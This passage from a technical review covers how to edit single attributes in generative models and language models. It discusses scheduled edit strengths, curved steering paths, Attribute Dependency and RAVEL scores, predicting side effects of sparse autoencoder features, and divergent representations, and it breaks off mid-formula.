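The mathematical argument for this schedule assumes that the edit's effect at step t is proportional to its strength, s_tα_t, while the damage grows with the square of the strength, ½c_tα_t². A given total effect then does the least damage when α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t. In the four-block example, if the shares equal the sensitivities s_t and every block has the same c_t, the schedule has 36% more effect than a constant strength that does the same damage. The assumption is reasonable only for small edits. Because s_t and c_t can't be observed directly, the schedule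 uses the growth of the features as a proxy for their ratio.

The table gives averages over the three single-attribute tasks. Confidence is a classifier's confidence in the target, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | No edit: confidence, fluency | Constant strength | Scheduled strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
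| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
| DREAM | 30.8%, 3.75 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

In MDLM and DREAM, the schedule kept nearly all the control and made the text slightly more fluent. In SEDD and LLaDA, it also made the text more fluent but lowered confidence by about 9 and 10 points, respectively. Across all the tasks, the schedule gave better text in 82.2% of comparisons at equal confidence, but higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal text quality. These results support using the schedule to protect the text, but not to strengthen control.

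Scheduling also reduced changes to attributes that were not targets. In MDLM, these attributes shifted by up to 57 points with a constant strength and up to 33 points with the schedule. The choice of α also mattered less with scheduling, because using one α for all seven tasks lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points on average. Each of these edits moved 20 features per attribute, so an edit to a single feature may benefit more or less from scheduling.

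### Paths that bend

The edits described so far mostly move activations in a straight line. This causes problems when a model arranges the values of an attribute along a curve. Language models, for example, place the days of the week roughly on a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. A half-strength edit therefore produces an activation that the model rarely computes without editing.

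Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, published in May, followed the curve instead. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through them, where u is the position along the curve. For two activations h₀ and h₁ at positions u₀ and u₁, the two paths are

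straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

with t running from 0 to 1. The unit that an editor sets is then u, a position on a curve, and the direction of movement changes along the way.

They repeated this for months, letters and ages. The model's answer moved through the values in order on the curved path, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but jumped between values that are not neighbours on the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any one day or month. They then fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and measured how far the edited outputs were from it. The distance between two distributions p and q was −log Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical. On average, outputs from the straight path were 2.8 times as far from this second curve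 as outputs from the curved path.

Curved paths can also help with isolation. In another task, the model read word sequences produced by random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of words. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the activations and could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged, or the reverse. They found the same contrast between paths in a small video model of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the car was blurred or in no clear place, while on the curved path it moved smoothly uphill.

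Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve has no advantage if the goal is only to replace Monday with Thursday. It matters for partial edits, such as making an answer somewhat older. The method also needs labelled examples and a known order of values, and the language tests covered only the next token. Nobody has yet shown that abstract attributes such as flattery have a curve that an editor could follow.

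Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed the need for labels and a known order. They trained an encoder so that two activations are far apart in its code when they lead to very different output distributions. They then looked for the shortest path between two activations, as measured in that code. The user supplies only the list of possible answers, such as the names of the seven days.

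The table shows how far the outputs in each study strayed from the model's normal outputs. Lower numbers are better and can be compared only within a study.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight | Wurgaft and colleagues: labelled curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight | Oozeer and colleagues: labelled curve | Oozeer and colleagues: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
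| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. In all four tasks, the model gave the target more probability at the end of the learned path, from 0.074 versus 0.060 for letters to 0.785 versus 0.138 for ages.

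However, the comparison is uneven because the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the straight line and the labelled curve changed only a 64-dimensional part. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on those same 64 dimensions, the edits did no better than a straight line in the weekday and month tests they ran. Much of the advantage may therefore come from overwriting the whole activation, which also erases whatever else the prompt had stored there. Testing a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would help settle this. In Oozeer and colleagues' runs, which used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled curve scored about the same as a straight line, slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages. Its clear advantage in the earlier study may depend on the exact model or set-up.

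### Directions that hold named attributes still

An editor can also choose a path by what the edit must leave unchanged. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) uses a function f(z) for the features to hold fixed and a function c(z) for the features to change. A small step δ changes these features by about J_fδ and J_cδ, where the matrices J_f and J_c contain the derivatives of f and c at z. The method looks for steps of a given length that make J_cδ as large as possible while keeping J_fδ close to zero. It finds all the directions in which f does not change to first order, then takes the leading eigenvectors of J_cᵀJ_c restricted to those directions.

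With one attribute to change and one to keep, this is a projection. Suppose that for a given picture, hair length has the gradient (2, 0, 1) and age has the gradient (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the component along the age gradient leaves (1, −1, 1). A small step in this direction changes hair length but not age. Shen and colleagues subtracted components in the same way but used fixed directions for the whole latent space, while Rayleigh EigenDirections are specific to each picture.

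"To first order" means the guarantee holds only for small steps. For example, if the held feature is f = z₁² + z₂² and the edit starts at (1, 0), where f = 1, the direction (0, 1) leaves f unchanged to first order. Moving 0.1 in that direction raises f by 0.01, but moving 1 raises it by 1, so ten times the distance produces a hundred times the error. Recomputing the direction after every step of 0.1 reduces the error over a total distance of 1 to 0.1.

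Balakrishnan and colleagues tested both kinds of path on StyleGAN2 faces. They changed the hair, or the position of points on the face, while trying to keep fixed the 512 numbers that a face-recognition network uses to identify a person. Across 50 starting faces, the recomputed path altered identity less than the straight one and changed the hair or face points just as much. The recomputed path takes a lot of computation, because each new set of directions requires 1,025 runs of the generator and the networks that measure the features.

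The latent code has 512 numbers, so holding 512 features exactly fixed could leave no direction free for the edit. The method therefore enforces the strongest constraints and lets the features drift slightly in the remaining directions. In pictures of living rooms, a lamp or sofa that was supposed to stay fixed often moved a little at each step. Flaws also became more prominent as the path entered regions that the generator rarely uses.

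The method is a poor choice for the eyeglasses edit. A small latent step usually doesn't add or remove glasses, so the derivative is near zero and noise can obscure it. Balakrishnan and colleagues think a fixed direction for the whole latent space is probably better for such attributes. Like Shen's subtraction, the method also protects only the features the editor lists.

### Starting from a real photograph

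To edit a real photograph, the editor must first find latent values that reproduce it. Restricted Boltzmann machines do not need this step because the photograph goes straight into the visible layer, and variational autoencoders already have an encoder to find the values. For an adversarial generator, the editor can train a separate encoder or use latent optimisation, which adjusts the latent values by gradient descent until the generated picture matches the photograph.

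The most accurate conversion of a photograph can be a bad starting point for an edit. StyleGAN2 computes all its style parameters from the 512 numbers of w. Optimising w alone keeps the result close to what the generator normally produces, but may miss details of the photograph. Optimising the 9,216 numbers of W+ or the 9,088 style parameters gives a closer match, partly by using combinations that the generator never produces by itself. The picture may look right there, but the generator wasn't trained on the surrounding points, so a small edit can look unnatural.

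Wu and colleagues saw a related effect when they built W+ codes by giving each of the 18 layers a different random w. The faces looked somewhat less natural, and the number of attributes common enough to study fell from 31 to 25. For real photographs, they combined an encoder with latent optimisation. An encoder can supply a plausible but rough starting point, and a short optimisation can then recover some of the missing detail without moving far from that point.

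Decoding the converted photograph once without an edit helps isolate conversion error, which is the difference between this reconstruction and the original. The editor should measure collateral change against the reconstruction, so that conversion error is not also counted as collateral change.

### A procedure for setting the strength

1. Choose a scale that suits the unit, such as standard deviations of its normal values, a multiple of its highest normal activity, or a fraction of the typical activation length. Note the range that it covers in unedited output.
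2. Divide the samples at random into a tuning set and a test set. Both should include the kinds of sample on which the edit will be used.
3. Decide in advance how much collateral change is acceptable.
4. On the tuning set, sweep the strength from zero until the target attribute stops changing or the output breaks down. Keep the prompt, noise and other settings the same throughout. If the model generates in steps, try applying the edit during different parts of the process.
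5. Plot the change in the target attribute against the collateral change, with one point for each strength.
6. Choose the lowest strength that achieves the required target change within the limit. If none does, look for another unit or path.
7. Apply that strength to the test set without further adjustment.
8. Report the whole curve, the chosen point, the test result and how much the results vary between samples.

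A hypothetical sweep for adding glasses illustrates the choice. Collateral change is the average shift in the other attributes' classifier scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Strength | Faces that gain glasses | Collateral change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.65 |

If the editor needs at least 80% success and accepts a collateral change of up to 0.20, the choice is a strength of 1.5. Raising the strength to 2 would add glasses to another 3% of faces and nearly double the collateral change. The full curve also allows a fair comparison with other units. If a second unit adds glasses to 88% of faces with a collateral change of 0.10, it is the better unit for this edit, even if it needs a strength of 4.

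## Measuring what else changed

An editor must decide how to measure collateral change before setting a limit on it. Some common scores describe a whole representation, and others describe the effect of an edit. Most scores for representations measure how well the units predict the attributes, without editing anything. In the cartoon example, unit C would look informative on such a score because it turns on whenever a face has glasses, but editing it changes nothing because it has no outgoing connections.

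### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Wu and colleagues used three scores of this kind to compare the latent spaces of StyleGAN2. To compute them, they trained a predictor for each attribute, with the latent units as inputs. The importance Rᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributes to the prediction of attribute j.

Disentanglement is high when each unit matters for only one attribute. Dividing unit i's importances by their sum gives the share pᵢⱼ that falls on each of the K attributes, and the unit's score is

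Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

A unit's score is 1 if all its importance falls on one attribute and 0 if it is spread equally across all of them. With two attributes and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is only 0.53, so even a small second role lowers the score a lot. The overall score is the average over the units, weighted by their importance.

Completeness applies the same kind of formula to each attribute and is high when a single unit has most of the importance for predicting that attribute. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors.

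Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with classifiers for the CelebA attributes. For each of the 31 sufficiently common attributes, they kept only the highest-scoring 2% of faces and the lowest-scoring 2%. They trained the predictors on half of these faces and tested them on the rest. A second comparison used faces made from random W+ codes and covered 25 attributes.

| Comparison | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
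|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S (StyleSpace) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S (StyleSpace) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

W and S predict the attributes almost equally well, but S separates them into individual units much better. StyleSpace's disentanglement score fell from 0.75 to 0.63 between the two comparisons even though both used the same generator, so scores from different sets of samples are not comparable. Keeping only extreme faces makes the attributes easier to predict, which probably helps explain why informativeness is so close to 1.

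These scores are useful for deciding which units to search, but they give little information about any particular edit because they average over thousands of units. For example, the earring channel also changes gender, even though it belongs to the space with the best scores.

### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues proposed Attribute Dependency to measure edits directly. Classifiers score each picture before and after the edit, and the measure uses their logits instead of probabilities because probabilities hardly change near 0 and 1. A classifier therefore gives almost the same probability to light and heavy lipstick.

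Let Δlᵢ be the change in the logit for attribute i, and σᵢ the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated pictures. If t is the target attribute and there are k others, then

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ_{i≠t} |Δlᵢ|/σᵢ]

max-AD = E[max_{i≠t} |Δlᵢ|/σᵢ]

where E is the average over pictures. Lower values mean better isolation. Suppose an edit moves the target by 1.5 standard deviations and four other attributes by 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. For this picture, the mean is 0.60/4 = 0.15 and the maximum is 0.30.

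Wu and colleagues print both formulas without the absolute value bars in the main text and the appendix. But the appendix describes measuring the "magnitude of change", so they may have taken absolute values without writing them. *SC2GAN* (2023), a later comparison of face-editing methods, states that it uses absolute changes.

The choice can greatly change the result. If the first change in the example were −0.30 instead of 0.30, the signed changes would have a mean of 0 and a maximum of 0.15. Signed changes can also cancel between pictures, so an edit that makes half the faces older and the other half younger could appear to leave age unchanged. It is safest to take absolute values before averaging and to report the signed averages separately, since those show a consistent shift in one direction.

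Absolute values also have a drawback, because random noise in the classifiers no longer cancels out. Suppose noise moves each of 30 other attributes independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the same scale. An edit with no collateral change would then have a mean-AD of about 0.04 and a max-AD of about 0.12. Wu and colleagues measured this noise floor with a control group. They kept the style parameters fixed and changed only the random noise that the generator adds at each layer, which alters fine details of hair, skin and background.

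### Comparing methods at equal target change

Wu and colleagues used Attribute Dependency to compare their single-channel edits with two methods that move the latent code along a direction. GANSpace finds the directions in which the latent codes vary most, and a person then looks for useful ones. For the second method, Wu and colleagues applied InterFaceGAN, the boundary method of Shen and colleagues, in W.

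Wu and colleagues compared the methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, starting with faces that showed little or none of the target attribute. For each face and method, they searched for the edit strength that moved the target logit by a set amount, from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. They then calculated the scores for every method on the same 3,000 faces.

The single channels had the lowest mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes across the whole range. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by the face-recognition network FaceNet. In the pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, its lipstick edit sometimes produced a noticeably different person, and GANSpace's lipstick edit changed the lightness of the face.

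This is good evidence that the channels isolate these three attributes better than the other directions tested, but not that single channels are better in general, because each attribute was already known to have a controlling channel. The comparison also included only faces for which the search succeeded with every method, so it didn't penalise methods that often failed.

Matching the target change matters because collateral change usually grows with strength. Here is an invented example with two methods:

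| Target change | Method A: mean-AD | Method B: mean-AD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Comparing A at 0.5 with B at 1.5 would make A appear to cause only a third as much unintended change, although B is the better method for the stronger edit. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) therefore reports the change in the target alongside Attribute Dependency. It attributes the poor scores of StyleCLIP, which edits faces from text descriptions, to a tendency to edit too strongly.

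Yan and colleagues proposed dividing the target change by the average change in the other attributes to compare edits of different strengths. But this ratio also depends on strength. In the invented example, it falls from 10 to 7.5 for method A and rises from 6.25 to 10 for method B.

Their own results suggest the same problem. For gender, they report a ratio of 1.89 for StyleSpace and 4.54 for their single-channel method, yet both papers rank the same channel first. If both ratios come from that channel, the difference must come from something else, such as the edit strength or the test faces. Plotting a curve of collateral change against target change avoids this problem.

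### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, uses questions instead of classifiers. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes that a model can state, such as a city's country, language and time zone.

The edit copies a feature's value from one prompt to another. To change the country the model gives for Paris, the program runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, stores the value of the chosen feature, and substitutes that value when it runs the model on a prompt about Paris. If the model then completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French", the edit has changed the country without changing the language.

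Two scores summarise many such tests:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the model gives the second city's value.
- Isolation is the share of questions about another attribute for which the model still gives the original city's value, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores. An edit that does nothing scores close to 100% on Isolation and close to zero on Cause, so its overall score is close to 50%. Any overall score near 50% is therefore poor.

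Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace, a set of directions, so that copying its contents changes the target. Its multi-task version (MDAS) also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes alone. These are the scores for cities that did not appear in training:

| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Isolation | Language: Cause | Language: Isolation |
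|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 74.0% | 36.3% |
| MDAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

DAS changed the country most often but disturbed most of the other answers. Training for isolation lowered Cause by 18 points and raised Isolation by 53. The sparse autoencoder scored 91.8% for language, but this is not impressive because its edits hardly ever changed the language. Its overall score across all five entity types was 48.6%, about what an edit that does nothing would get.

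Country and language were hard to separate with every method that used labels, as were latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence about how the model stores these facts. Which answers should change also depends on the purpose of the edit. A perfect Isolation score would require the model to place Paris in Japan and still in Europe. That standard suits a test of whether an edit is isolated, but not a causal counterfactual, in which moving a city to another country would change its continent too.

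### Later results on the same measures

*HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to choose which words' activations to edit and which subspace to copy. For cities in Llama 3 8B, it reached a Cause score of 70.8% and an Isolation score of 93.9%, compared with 55.8% and 77.9% for MDAS. The paper warns that such a powerful search could learn to produce the right answers without finding where the model stores the attribute.

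*SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to sparse autoencoders by training a mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used this version to test a new kind of dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. Its encoder computes the features' activities in repeated steps, so that features accounting for the same part of an activation suppress one another. With 524,288 features, it scored 0.800 for Cause and 0.854 for Isolation. A standard dictionary of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, scored 0.719 and 0.776.

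The mask can select many features, so these results do not show that editing one is enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the same procedure selected 12,900 features from one dictionary and 2,828 from another, starting from 5,000 records. Anyone who wants to edit a single feature has to limit the mask to one feature and measure again.

Another benchmark, *MIB* (2025), includes a smaller version of the city test, with questions about country, continent and language. Its score is the share of all answers that are correct after the edit. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added a random subspace of the same size as a control. The table gives average accuracy over the layers of Gemma-2-2B.

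| Attribute to change | Copying the whole activation | Random subspace | Best method (DAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 48% | 61% | 75% |
| Country | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Language | 45% | 55% | 62% |

The best method reached 57% accuracy for country, only 7 points above the random subspace's 50%. Half the questions ask about an attribute that should stay the same, and an edit with no effect gets those right. The random subspace did even better for continent, probably because many pairs of cities are on the same continent. At the best layer, DAS had a clearer advantage, with 67% for country against 51% for the random subspace.

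### Forecasting side effects before editing

All these measures require making the edit first, which is slow for a dictionary with many thousands of features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether statistics that are faster to compute could identify, before any edit, the features that can be steered with few side effects. The study covered 300 features in each of four settings: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own dictionaries.

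Each edit added a feature's decoder direction once, at the last token of a passage. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some hardly activated it, and some were chosen at random. Duan then measured two things.

Stability measures whether the edit pushes the output the same way in different passages. If Δℓₓ is the vector of changes in all the next-token logits for passage x, and m is the average of these vectors, then

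stability = average over x of |cos(Δℓₓ, m)|.

Collateral spread measures how widely the edit disturbs a later layer. It is the number of features in a fixed panel that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of Δℓₓ. Without this division, features would score low simply because their effects are weak.

A feature can do well on both measures and still be a poor choice for editing. For example, a feature that reliably produces nonsense would count as stable. The panel count also includes changes that are part of the intended effect, because the study doesn't assign each feature a target attribute.

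The predictors came from four groups: the geometry of the feature's encoder and decoder directions, how often and how strongly it is active, which other features are active with it, and how much its decoder direction would directly change the next-token logits. Some of these should help because adding αd to the edited activation changes a later feature j by approximately α(gⱼ·d), where gⱼ is the gradient of feature j with respect to that activation. A direction that overlaps with many such gradients will disturb many features.

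A regression on these statistics, excluding activation strength, predicted side effects moderately well. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of disturbed features, before dividing by effect size, was 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. Predictions based only on how often a feature is active were much worse in all four settings.

The best single predictor varied by model and by outcome. In GPT-2-small, it was crowding, which is how closely a feature's decoder direction aligns with those of its nearest neighbours. Crowding also predicted stability best in Pythia, but the direct effect on the logits predicted collateral change better in both Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector predicted stability best.

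Duan then used the predictions to pick features left out of the fitting, and tested these features on new passages. Each group contained 25 to 32 features.

| Setting | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Collateral spread: predicted clean | Collateral spread: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
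| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predicted-clean features were significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2-small. In Pythia they were significantly better only for stability, and in Gemma and Llama only for collateral spread. The improvement in spread was just 4% in Gemma. In Llama it was about a quarter, which could save an editor a useful amount of work.

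The predictors probably failed to carry over because the dictionaries differ. Decoder directions are most crowded in GPT-2-small and Pythia, where crowding was a useful predictor. They are much less crowded in Gemma, where more features are active together. In Llama, features differ greatly in how much they directly affect the logits, which gives the predictor based on that effect more variation to use. Duan treats these differences only as a possible explanation. The four settings change the model and the type of dictionary together, so the study can't separate their effects.

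Changing only the size of the dictionary altered the result. When the Llama dictionary had 128,000 features instead of 32,000, the statistics still predicted side effects, but using them to choose features improved stability rather than collateral spread.

The edit strength may matter as well. Duan used a strength of 1 in all four settings, but that may disturb one model much more than another. An editor working with a new dictionary should measure the side effects of a few hundred features, fit the predictors to those measurements, and use them to rank the remaining features.

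### What the measures miss

Classifiers learn the correlations in their training data. Wu and colleagues found that the logits were wrong for some men with strong lipstick and some women with grey hair, indicating that these features were absent. They therefore used the change in the logit rather than its sign. This only partly solves the problem, because an edit that makes a woman's face more masculine may lower the lipstick score even though her lipstick is the same. The measure would then show a collateral change that never happened. Checking each classifier on unusual combinations, such as men with lipstick, shows how large this error is.

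A classifier can also respond to details that hardly matter to a viewer. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) reports a higher Attribute Dependency for its glasses edit than for the StyleSpace channel. The paper's explanation is that the classifiers may detect the slight changes its edit makes to the whole picture, whereas the channel changes only the area around the eyes. Classifiers also give unpredictable scores when an edit is so strong that the picture no longer looks real.

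Attribute scores miss changes to any attribute that isn't labelled. CelebA has no label for eye colour, for example, so an edit could turn every brown eye blue without directly affecting any of the 40 scores. Broader measures such as LPIPS or a face-recognition network can detect some of these changes, but they also detect the intended change.

In an arithmetic example, Muratore and Mathis trained two versions of an edit that made a language model give one of two listed sums. Training for version A depended only on which of the two sums was more likely, while training for version B also rewarded keeping their combined probability high.

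| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The requested sum is the likelier of the two | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| The model writes the requested sum when free to write anything | 63.7% | 75.0% |
| Probability left on the two sums | 0.291 | 0.661 |

Someone who compared only the two listed sums would choose version A, even though that version moved most of the probability to other outputs. For edits to single-token answers, Muratore and Mathis also compared the probabilities of all the unlisted tokens before and after the edit. This check is useful for any language model.

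Averages can hide large changes. If an edit moves one of 30 other attributes by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged, mean-AD is only 0.05. Max-AD would reveal that change, but it still averages each attribute over pictures, so an edit that moves one attribute by 3 standard deviations in one face out of 50, and changes nothing in the other faces, has a max-AD of 0.06. *RAVEL*'s averages have the same weakness. With new wordings of the questions, MDAS scored 70.6% overall for cities, but its Cause score for language was only 20.0%.

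*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) presents a grid showing how much each edit changes each attribute, averaged over 1,000 images, so one badly affected attribute stands out. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* counts an edit as a success only if the target label changes and every other label stays the same. This test exposes failures in individual images but misses changes too small to flip a label.

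People can notice changes that nobody thought to list, but they are poor at detecting small, consistent ones. Few raters would notice a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a person's apparent age. A classifier can detect it easily over many faces. If the shift varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 faces has a standard error of 0.005. Such a shift may not matter in a single portrait, but it could bias a set of edited faces used to train or test another program. Raters should also see some pairs without an edit, to measure how often they report changes that aren't there.

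### A minimum report for a clean edit

Anyone who claims that an edit changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone should report at least the following:

1. The target attribute, the changes that count as part of it, and the list of other features, all fixed before the final test.
2. The unit, the edit strength, how many units the search covered, and how many test samples the results leave out and why.
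3. How often the target changed, according to a measure that played no part in choosing the unit or the strength.
4. The absolute change in each of the other features, with the mean, the maximum and the share of samples in which any feature moved by more than a stated limit.
5. At least one broad measure of unlisted changes, such as identity for faces or the probabilities of all other tokens for text.
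6. The same measurements with no edit, to show the noise in the measures.
7. The same measurements for randomly chosen units, with edits of equal size.
8. A comparison with the best alternative method at equal target change.
9. Randomly chosen examples, together with the worst ones.

For the random units, equal size means the same number of standard deviations for a style channel, or an added vector of the same length for a sparse autoencoder feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared single features with a matched random direction. One random unit may be unusually harmless or disruptive, so it is better to test about 20 and report their range. This control can't replace the comparison in item 8, because a random unit will rarely change the target.

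Suppose the hypothetical glasses edit from the previous section gave these results at a strength of 1.5, with changes in standard deviations:

| Measure | No edit | Random units (average) | Glasses unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces that gain glasses | 0% | 1% | 88% |
| Mean change in the other attributes | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Change in apparent age | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Faces in which any other attribute moves by more than 1 | 0% | 2% | 27% |

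The random units show that the size of the disturbance explains neither the glasses nor most of the collateral change. The mean of 0.16 was within the editor's limit of 0.20, but most of the collateral change was in age. This unit reliably adds glasses but also makes people look older, so the editor should look for another unit or correct for age before calling the edit clean.

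## What a successful edit shows about the model

Suppose an editor sets one unit and 88 of 100 test faces gain glasses. This shows that changing the unit can add glasses to faces like these, at this edit strength, in this model. Three stronger claims don't follow, and each needs its own test: that the model normally uses the unit to generate glasses, that no other unit can do the same, and that the unit represents only glasses.

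### Removal, substitutes and other datasets

To test whether the model normally uses the unit, the editor can remove it by holding it at its usual value for faces without glasses, then generate many faces and count how many wear glasses. If the share drops well below its usual level, the model relies on the unit. A random unit held fixed in the same way serves as the control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, also runs separate tests, adding a direction to see whether the output changes and erasing it to see whether the model needs it.

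If removing a unit changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive parts of a language model took over after the researchers disabled another part. A unit can therefore contribute to a model's output in ordinary use even if removing it has no visible effect.

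Substitutes cause a similar problem. Suppose a face has glasses whenever unit D or unit E is on, and both are on in every face with glasses. Removing either one leaves the glasses in place, but removing both eliminates them. An editor can look for substitutes by repeating the search with the first unit held fixed, then removing the units it finds, separately and together.

To check what the unit stands for, the editor has to look at what activates it in several datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that the examples that activate a single neuron most strongly can suggest different meanings in different datasets. A unit that seems to respond only to glasses in celebrity portraits might respond to bicycle wheels in street photographs. The editor should also repeat the edit on each dataset.

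### Activations that never occur naturally

All these tests can mislead if the edit produces activations that the model never computes by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues call these activations divergent representations and show that they are hard to avoid (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, November 2025).

Changing one raw unit and keeping the others will almost always produce some divergent activations. For example, if the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, they include the points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough such swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

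Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and copying a trained subspace. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differ from each other.

Some divergence from the model's usual activations is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later changes. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never normally occurs alongside the other values. Whether a divergence matters also depends on what the edit is meant to show. Adding v leaves the layer's output unchanged but changes the individual products that sum to it, so it could mislead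 someone studying single weights.

Other divergent activations switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs of that kind. In Grant and colleagues' example, an activation has four values and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B activation.

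| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class, but the first does so only through u₃, which no natural input activates. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this edit had used the network's normal route to class A.

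Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural class-A activations. Here, the network then no longer assigns it to class A. But this check can't isolate the hidden pathway, because it also cancels the second edit, which never used u₃. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A activations, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A.

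A hidden pathway can also change how the model responds to context. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the first edit, the network switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, compared with 1.25 without the edit. An editor who tested only low context values would miss this change.

Their remedy applies to methods that train the direction or subspace to edit. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

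L = ½‖x′ − m‖² − ½cos(x′, m)

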